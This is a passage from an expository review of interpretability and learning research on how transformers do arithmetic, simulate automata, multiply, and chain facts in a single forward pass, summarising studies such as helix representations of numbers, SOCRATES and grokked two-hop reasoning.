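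Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed an actual algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the representation of a number $a$ fits a shape they call a generalised helix, which combines $a$ itself with its position on four circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

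On the circle with $T = 10$, each step of 1 turns the point by 36 degrees, so all numbers with the same last digit share a position. Adding numbers then means adding angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle with $T = 100$ locates the sum among the numbers from 0 to 99.

GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted helix instead of the real representation. This restored the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real representation and 3.09 for a polynomial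 fit with the same number of terms.

The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, so the rotation itself remains a hypothesis. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, and they say the method may be one of several that work together.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found something similar with a different method, described in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then graphs how that component's features influence one another on a given prompt. In 2025 they used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59.

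The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, going from "about 36 plus about 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit with what amounts to a small addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The last-digit feature is also active outside plain sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model used it to predict that an observation that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45, since such observations lasted about 39 minutes. The feature also helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. Swapping it for a feature that adds 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. These are case studies of single prompts, and the graph describes the imitation, which may differ from the original model.

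### Do the accounts conflict?

The helix and the rules of thumb mostly describe the same neurons at different levels. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, and a rule describes when one neuron responds. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the input to GPT-J's important neurons is well approximated by a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. For example, if a neuron's input follows $\cos\left(36^\circ \times (a+b-5)\right)$, it is 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and at most 0.31 otherwise. If the neuron is active only above 0.5, it will appear to follow a rule for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. A neuron whose input follows a long wave will appear to follow a rule for a range. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also match Zhou and colleagues' division into rough size and last digit.

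Researchers still disagree about whether the rules add up to an algorithm. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues see no such coherent procedure, and they consider Fourier features one part of a more complicated mechanism. The two teams also tested the models under different conditions. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in the helix study, which used numbers below 100 and a prompt with instructions, but only 23% in the heuristics study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark's rotation account could be a good description of what GPT-J does when it adds well. It covers whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5 less well, since for these the helix captured less of what the model uses than a generic statistical summary did.

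Later work has mostly added detail. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. It also cites a finding that a model's accuracy depends on how closely its output representation follows clean waves. The second finding would fit Nikankin and colleagues' result that errors come from weak contributions to the right answer, since a distorted wave would contribute less to that answer.

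These results all concern models that read each number as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which reads one digit at a time, must need extra steps to combine the digits.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If a model learned a separate set of rules for every way of writing a calculation, its solution would be very long. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models do this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They posed the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, ranked the important neurons separately for each format, and checked which neurons appeared in all three rankings.

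The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, so the most important neurons are the most widely shared. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer recovered almost all of the faithfulness. This test left the attention heads and the layers before 16 intact, so it covers only the late stage of the calculation.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. But the two runs had the same numbers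 and the same correct answer, and these neurons write the answer, so the copying may have delivered a finished answer to the failed run. The result does show that the late layers express the answer in the same way across formats.

The rules are less stable across formats than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats (53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations). But the average overlap between the sets for any two formats was 0.75, where 1 means identical sets.

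### What a bag of rules costs

The rules need little serial depth. Once attention has copied the numbers to the final position, each rule takes one neuron, and many rules can run in parallel. Although the rules are spread over layers 16 to 32, a late rule need not depend on an earlier one, because every layer adds to the same running total. Some steps do depend on earlier ones, since GPT-J builds its helix before using it and some rules pass information to later neurons.

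The reduction in depth is modest here because adding three-digit numbers by columns takes only about three steps. Long multiplication is a harder test of whether models avoid depth.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could complete 80% of their prompts with 1% of its neurons, which is 4,587. Each neuron has 4,096 input weights and as many output weights, so together they perform about 38 million multiplications per forward pass at the final position alone, while adding two two-digit numbers by columns takes a handful of operations. Every forward pass takes the same amount of compute, so training doesn't penalise the extra work.

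The rules also take many bits to describe. If each of the 3,200 addition neurons in Llama3-8B is treated as a rule with two settings below 1,000, such as the ends of a range, then at 10 bits per setting the rules take roughly 64,000 bits, not counting the strength of each one. A complete table for adding numbers from 0 to 300 would have 90,601 entries of about 9.2 bits each, or about 836,000 bits. The rules are therefore about 13 times shorter than the table, but much longer than the Python expression "a+b", which takes 24 bits. Reusing the rules across formats means the same description covers more tasks, but it doesn't make the description shorter.

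If these results reflect an inductive bias, it favours shallow solutions, not ones that are short or need little computation. But they may not reflect a bias towards shallowness, as none of the studies compares the rules with a deeper method that reaches the same accuracy in the same model. Training may instead produce rules because it can build them one at a time. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 lowers the loss as soon as it appears, whereas a single stage of a longer procedure does not. Gradient descent could therefore build a bag of rules even if it had no bias towards shallow solutions, and the gradual growth of the rules in Pythia fits this explanation.

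At least one model uses more steps than it needs for arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B adds quantities that wrap around, such as months and hours. A transformer can learn to do this in one step, but Llama-3.1-8B computes an ordinary sum with its Fourier features and then converts it. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to 2, February. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons, which the model reuses across several kinds of question. Here training produced a general circuit plus an extra step rather than a shallower, specialised circuit. The study covers a single model, and ordinary sums are probably far more common in its training text than sums of months, so the general circuit may have formed first.

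## Do transformers replace step-by-step algorithms with shallower ones?

Column addition takes so few steps that rules of thumb save little depth. For other tasks, the obvious method takes a hundred steps or more, each depending on the one before. A transformer with a few dozen layers can't run such a method one step per layer, yet it can often produce the right answer in a single forward pass. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains how this is possible and tests whether gradient descent finds such shallow solutions.

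### A hundred steps in a few layers

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $\sigma_t$ is the $t$-th symbol and $\delta$ is a fixed table of transitions. The simplest interesting case is the parity counter, which has two states, 0 and 1. Reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it alone, so the final state shows whether the number of 1s is odd. Starting from 0 and reading 1011, the machine passes through the states 1, 1, 0 and 1. An input of length $T$ takes $T$ steps, because each state depends on the previous one.

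But one can work out what a stretch of input does to the state without knowing the state. The pair 10 switches it and the pair 11 leaves it alone, so 1011 switches it, for example from 0 to 1. Combining neighbours in pairs, as in pairwise addition, therefore handles 100 symbols in seven rounds. This works for every finite automaton, because each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and two of these functions combine into one. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can therefore simulate any finite automaton with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of $T$.

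Parity needs only one layer, whatever the input length. An attention head that gives every position equal weight computes the average of the symbols, which is 3/4 for 1011. The average and the length together determine the count, 3. The MLP then maps odd counts to 1 and even counts to 0, though it needs more neurons as the number of possible counts grows.

Liu and colleagues also prove that depth need not grow with $T$ for a large class of automata called solvable. These automata break down into counters and resettable memory cells, each of which takes one layer. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects through a series of shuffles is not solvable. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate it on inputs of every length, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same.

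Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts, meaning only that their depth grows more slowly than the input length. Unlike the texture and word-overlap shortcuts, such a solution can be correct on every input. It doesn't necessarily reduce total compute, since the width in the general construction for solvable automata grows exponentially with the number of states.

### What trained networks found

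Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Each network was trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. Automata with more complex structure needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, some attention heads located the most recent contact with a wall, as the hand-designed two-layer solution does. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

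The networks were trained on parity sequences in which each symbol had a 50% chance of being a 1. Their accuracy fell as this probability moved away from 50%, and it was lower for sequences with an unusual number of 1s. This is what one would expect from a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd. Fewer than one in a billion random 100-symbol sequences contain 80 or more 1s, so such a network would not learn whether a count of 80 is odd or even. A network that switched its state at every 1 would not need to have seen that count in training.

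Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal state after each symbol, kept perfect accuracy on both tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out the state after each symbol and to attend mostly to recent text. This transformer runs one forward pass per symbol, so it has enough sequential steps to follow the definition.

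Newer models still have trouble with such tasks. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the shuffling task into code whose printed output occasionally reveals the current order. Some recurrent networks did well, but transformers failed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that no pretrained model it tested, including closed frontier models, reliably tracked even solvable cases over long inputs.

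### Three possible causes

A network may learn a shallow solution because it has too few layers to run the step-by-step method, or because a partial rule is enough to fit the training data. Training may also favour the shallower method even when the network could run either one and both fit the data. Only this last case is an inductive bias toward shallowness.

The automata experiments don't test whether training prefers shallow solutions. Applying an automaton's definition to one symbol per layer would take 100 layers for 100 symbols, and the networks had at most 16. Only shallow solutions were available, and the experiments show that gradient descent can find them. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), the number of layers limits state tracking in general, unless the updates happen to combine into something simpler.

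### Long multiplication

Long multiplication is a better test of whether models learn a procedure or match familiar fragments. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied it alongside logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, and used the length of the longest path to measure how many steps depend on one another in sequence.

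"Faith and Fate" trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of limited size. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Continuing for 420,000 steps, far beyond the point where accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off, made no difference. The paper's other two tasks showed the same pattern.

Some of the model's partial successes came from patterns that need almost no multi-step work. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit is closely related to their first digits. Dziri and colleagues found that the problems the model got right needed partial calculations that had appeared more often in the training data than those needed for the problems it got wrong. In one setting, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems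 followed written working that contained at least one mistake, so the model had probably memorised some of those answers.

This is only indirect evidence of matching, because Dziri and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' internal activity. A lack of layers can't be the whole explanation. They trained GPT-3 to write out every step, which gave it an extra forward pass for each token, and it still failed on larger problems. Part of the reason may be that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 50-step calculation correctly only about 60% of the time.

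Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside networks that succeeded and failed. They trained transformers with two layers from scratch on products of two four-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits, counted from the right starting at 0, the calculation keeps a running value for each position $k$ of the answer:

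$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

The last digit of $\hat c_k$ is the answer's digit at position $k$, and the remaining digits are the carry. For 12 × 34, the values are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry from 10. This gives 408. A middle digit of a longer product depends on many pairs of digits.

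With ordinary training on questions and answers, the network got only about 1% of whole products right, even on its training data, though it got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit first, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between. A network with 12 layers did no better.

Two changes to the training fixed this. In the first, the training examples initially included the written working, and Bai and colleagues removed a few tokens of it after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The resulting network reached 100% accuracy without writing any working. In the second, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for representing $\hat c_k$ internally, and accuracy reached 99%. Both networks had two layers, like the one that failed. In the network trained with disappearing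 working, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the products needed.

So the failed network had enough layers for a correct solution, and its training data required one, but gradient descent got stuck on a solution that fitted the data badly. This is therefore not a case of training preferring one good solution to another. The outer digits depend on only a few inputs, so learning them lowers the loss at once, while a middle digit needs several products to be in place together. A signal about the intermediate values fixed the problem without more depth. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. When the digit products form a grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a model with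 321 parameters can do the task.

### Accurate predictions without the general rule

Training may also not require a network to learn the full method. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation its predictions account for) above 0.9999.

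Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, to test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, so the force did not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law from the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

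The original task didn't require forces, however. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse, and a rule for continuing ellipses is enough to predict its path. The network could have learned Newton's law and didn't, but that doesn't mean it learned the method with fewer steps, since computing a force from two masses and a distance takes only a handful of operations. The test also measures what the network learns when it adapts to a new task, which is only indirect evidence of how it predicted orbits.

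The same applies to Othello, a board game in which each move can flip the opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but usually allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all the training rewarded. Recurrent networks can update an internal state after every move, but they also treated different boards with the same legal moves as more alike, so a shortage of sequential steps can't be the only reason for this.

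That shortage may still matter inside a transformer. The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined an 8-layer transformer trained on Othello and found many independent rules, each of which works out a small part of the board. It tentatively concluded that the network has no single compact algorithm, though one was hard to rule out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) later used decision trees to automate the search for neurons that follow such rules. A game can last 60 moves, so updating the board one move per layer would take far more than 8 layers. A commenter on the post argued that the collection of rules may be close to the best the architecture allows.

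### When the network has enough layers

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) came closest to isolating the effect of training. Each problem was a list of facts, a list of rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a statement to prove. The step-by-step method applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. The problems needed at most six rounds.

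Zhang and colleagues first set the weights of the 12-layer BERT-base by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round. The hand-set model solved every problem that needed up to ten rounds, using a small fraction of its parameters. They then trained BERT-base on problems generated by one of two methods. For the "rules first" set, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. For the "answers first" set, they decided which statements were true and then picked rules consistent with them. Both methods can produce every possible problem.

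| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The correct method would be equally accurate on rules-first and answers-first problems. The trained networks relied partly on statistical clues instead, such as the number of rules. A statement is more likely to be provable when the problem has more rules, and in the rules-first data it was true in 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed this clue from most of the training data, accuracy on the hardest answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Many other clues remained, and some combinations of three determined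 the answer 99% of the time.

The network had enough layers for the correct method, and the clues still left errors on the training distribution that using those layers could have reduced. The failure must therefore come from training. This is evidence of a bias toward statistical clues, but it doesn't show that the network avoided the correct method because it takes more steps in sequence. As with the arithmetic rules of thumb, the clues may be easier to learn one at a time. A preference for short descriptions doesn't easily explain the result either, because the hand-made solution used the same weights in every layer after the first.

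To isolate a bias toward shallowness, an experiment would need a network with enough layers to run either of two methods that fit the data perfectly, and a way to lengthen one method without making it harder to learn. None of these experiments has both. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a 4-layer transformer learned to take three reasoning steps in sequence, so training doesn't always avoid using the available layers. On a version that required reasoning in parallel, a network of the same size succeeded only 11.9% of the time.

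*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) compares two methods that language models learn for tracking shuffled objects. One combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as in the seven-round calculation above. The other first works out whether the whole series amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out some possible orders, and then combines the shuffles. Li and colleagues could predict and control which method a model learned, but both methods are shallow, so the choice between them doesn't test whether training is biased against sequential computation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies a broader version of the task but does not establish when training leads transformers to shallow algebraic methods instead of sequential ones.

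## Can language models chain facts in a single pass?

Tracking shuffled objects or multiplying long numbers can take many steps in sequence. To test whether a language model can do just two in one forward pass, researchers ask it two-hop questions, which join two facts. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The model has to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. The year is the intermediate answer, which the question never states.

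A model that writes out its reasoning can write "1984" and look up the host in a later forward pass. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both lookups in the same pass, so earlier layers must find the year before later layers can look up the host.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model chained the facts. Johansson is American, and many documents mention both her and the United States, so training may have linked the two names directly. The model could then answer with one lookup, without using the year. It could also guess the United States without using her name, because that is a common answer to questions about countries. Both routes need fewer sequential steps than chaining, so two-hop questions are a small test of whether training favours shallow solutions.

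### Questions without a memorised link

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions that rules out most of these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped pairs whose first and last items have some other obvious connection, as Johansson and the United States do. They also dropped names that give away the intermediate answer, such as the University of Washington for a question that goes through its country. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents from public collections and removed every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document.

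To catch guessing, they also gave each model versions of the question with key information missing, such as "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If a model still answered correctly, they discarded that question for that model. They then counted how often a model answered the combined question correctly when it could recall each fact separately.

Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, but they got only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions right. GPT-4o got 92.8% right when it could write out its reasoning. The average score across models was about three times higher on a similar set of questions without the protections against shortcuts, so much of the apparent success in less careful tests probably comes from shortcuts.

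Accuracy varied widely with the type of intermediate answer. When it was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 84.5%. When it was a year, they got 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are low, close to the scores for years, because 6,975 of the questions go through a year and only 166 go through a country.

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. Yang and colleagues traced one such question through the training of OLMo 7B, a model whose training data is public. The model learned that Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is in the Philippines and that the country's anthem is "Lupang Hinirang". It became able to name the anthem when given the university only later, although the university and the anthem never appeared together in its training sequences. At some point in training, OLMo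 could recall both facts for 110 questions that it was unlikely to get right by guessing, but it answered only 13 of them correctly.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries than with years because facts about a country more often appear together, or already combined, in the training data. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the large gap between countries and years within the same model shows that having enough layers for two lookups doesn't guarantee that a model will chain the facts.

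### Invented facts

A search of public documents can't guarantee that a model never saw two names together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. In the November 2025 version of the study, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people. For example, a model might be trained on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

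There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the separate facts and the combined question, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the combined questions were used as the test. The researchers phrased every question and answer in 30 ways, so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

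All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the loss on the correct answers. It was almost the same as the loss on randomly shuffled answers, so these models didn't favour the right city even slightly.

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt. The training result is hard to interpret, because a document that names Russ before Showing trains the model to predict Showing from Russ, which could create the direct link the experiment was meant to exclude.

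The clearest evidence of chaining came from an experiment that joined invented facts to real ones. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, in its original training, but no document could have linked him to a fictional person. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it answered a little under a third of the questions for which it knew both facts.

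Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why replacing one invented fact with a real one made such a difference. They also warn that the failure with two invented facts may be a result of the experiment's design, since each intermediate person appeared in only one combined question. A model trained on ordinary text may have combined facts about Scala with many others.

### From Dallas to Austin

Looking inside a model can show whether it represents the intermediate answer and uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the same method that revealed how it adds 36 and 59. The trace showed that features for Texas became active and combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features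 for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The model therefore used the intermediate answer, and the two-step route ran alongside more direct shortcuts. Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents, so the model could have memorised a direct link, but it also learned the longer route. This bears on whether training favours shallow solutions, although the longer route may not have formed for this question, since facts about Texas are useful for many other purposes and the model can reuse them here.

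Models seem to process longer chains of facts in a less orderly way. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that join two, three or four facts. They copied the model's internal state at a chosen layer into a different prompt, then read the model's output to see which names the state contained. If a model looks up one fact after another, the intermediate answers should become readable in earlier layers than the final answer.

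When Llama 3 8B answered questions that chain two facts, the intermediate answer was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. With four facts, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them.

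Early answers could also come from a direct link or from a guess based on the question's wording. Liu and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model answered them correctly, but did not remove those whose first and last items might appear together in training text. When Llama 3 8B could recall every fact separately, it correctly answered 59% of two-fact questions, 41% of three-fact questions and 41% of four-fact questions. This fits poorly with strict step-by-step lookup, because a fourth lookup should normally lower accuracy, although the questions may have differed in other ways. An answer may also be readable before it is final, so its early appearance doesn't rule out later steps that confirm it.

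### Networks that learn to chain

Training a network from scratch on artificial facts gives researchers full control over its training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 entities, each connected to others by 20 relations, and on the answers to a sample of questions that combined two facts. They tested whether it could answer questions that combined facts in new ways.

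The network first memorised the training examples. After about 14,000 updates in one experiment, it answered over 99% of them correctly, but no more than 9.2% of the new combinations. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on new combinations only after about 50 times as many updates, a delay known as grokking. At first, changing the internal representation of the intermediate answer barely affected the output, so the network was probably linking each question directly to its answer. By the end, the first five layers looked up the intermediate answer and the last three used it to look up the final answer.

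The network learned the shallow solution first, then replaced it with the deeper one, possibly because the deeper one needs less storage. There were 40,000 separate facts, of which 38,000 could appear in combined training questions. With nine combined questions for each of these, the network had to fit 342,000 more answers. Memorising everything takes about 382,000 entries, while chaining takes at most 80,000, which is enough to store every fact twice. Wang and colleagues found that the network learned to chain sooner when the training data had more combined questions per fact. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities, and so the total amount of data, did not have this effect.

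Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the chains to four facts in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-style networks on facts about people, such as who instructs or advises whom, and on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table shows the smallest training set they tried with which a 12-layer network reached at least 80% accuracy on new questions. The last four columns come from a separate test on facts about 250 people, which used the same amounts of data but fewer layers.

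| Facts in the chain | Questions needed, 250 people | Questions needed, 500 people | Accuracy, 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Longer chains needed more layers and far more data. The largest training set contained only an eighth of the 16 million possible four-fact questions, so the network had learned something that applied to new questions. Yao and colleagues found that it looked up the intermediate people in order, with the earliest in layer 1 and later ones in deeper layers.

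They also prove that the number of layers must grow with the length of the chain, assuming that where the network attends doesn't depend on the person in the question. If $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ the number of facts in the chain, $p$ the bits of precision, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of attention heads, then for some sets of relations

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

This bound is too weak to explain the table. For their network, which has a width of 768 and 12 heads, the right-hand side is $k$ divided by about 1.2 million, assuming 16-bit numbers, so the bound doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million facts. The experiments are better evidence that short chains need several layers in practice.

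Yao and colleagues attribute the need for data mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they fixed the first two relations in every four-fact question, 20,000 questions were enough, down from 2 million. But fixing those relations also lets a network merge the first two lookups into one, so the test reduced both the number of combinations and the number of steps needed.

The order of training also mattered. When the network learned two-fact questions first, then three-fact ones, then four-fact ones, it needed 100,000 four-fact questions instead of 2 million. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start helped much less. The layers and easier questions were the same both times, so part of the difficulty was building a long circuit all at once. A network that learns short chains first can add each new lookup to a circuit that already works.

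### A second copy of every fact

Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of all the combined training questions, so their network saw these facts only on their own. It learned the facts but still couldn't chain them after 2 million updates.

The reason is that the network looks up the intermediate answer in its early layers, so it needs the fact that completes the chain in later layers. A fact that appears only on its own can stay in the early layers, and nothing in training rewards the network for storing another copy in later ones. In the Johansson example, the network might store the host of the 1984 Games only in layers before the one where it works out the year.

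Results on a different task support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two people, for instance by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both in the same early layers. It learned to compare people whose ages it had seen only as separate facts.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch, but tested the two halves of the chain separately. When the network had seen a fact only in isolation, it eventually learned to use that fact in new combinations as the first step of the chain, but never as the second.

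Zhang and colleagues found that the network had computed the answer to a single-fact question by about layer 5. The later layers only turned this internal result into an output, and a simple linear function could approximate them closely. In a two-fact question, the later layers have to combine the intermediate answer with the second relation and look up a new fact. Training on single facts never requires them to do this. Zhang and colleagues trained only the later layers on the missing facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially, although the network was not shown any of the combined answers.

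This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues failed to fix the problem by controlling where Llama 3 8B stored its facts. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the facts needed first and layers 12 to 24 on the facts needed second, but accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. The later layers had learned where Hay was born from questions that named her, but the combined question required them to start from an internal representation of her. Balesni and colleagues similarly suggest that a representation suited to outputting a name may not work as the input to another lookup.

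The most informative test reduces how much the network must store without shortening the chain. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers and the last four share the same weights, so a fact stored once was available in both halves. The network then learned, slowly, to chain facts it had seen only on their own. Zhang and colleagues found the same with a similar design, which succeeded on every type of combination they tested. The two lookups still had to happen one after the other, so sharing the weights shouldn't have helped if training had originally failed because it avoids sequential steps.

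The capacity needed to store facts where later layers can use them therefore explains these failures better than a preference for direct links. Networks tend to learn direct links first, but in the controlled experiments they stopped relying on those links once memorising every combination took a lot of capacity. The difference between countries and years in SOCRATES could have the same cause, if ordinary text often requires a model to work out which country is meant and then use facts about it, but rarely requires this for years. Nobody has tested this directly.

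Storage can't explain every failure, because models also struggle when they don't have to remember any facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put three people's birth years in the prompt, along with three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, got about half right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. Both facts were in the prompt, so the models must have lacked a reliable circuit for using one to find the other.

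## What changes inside a network when it groks?

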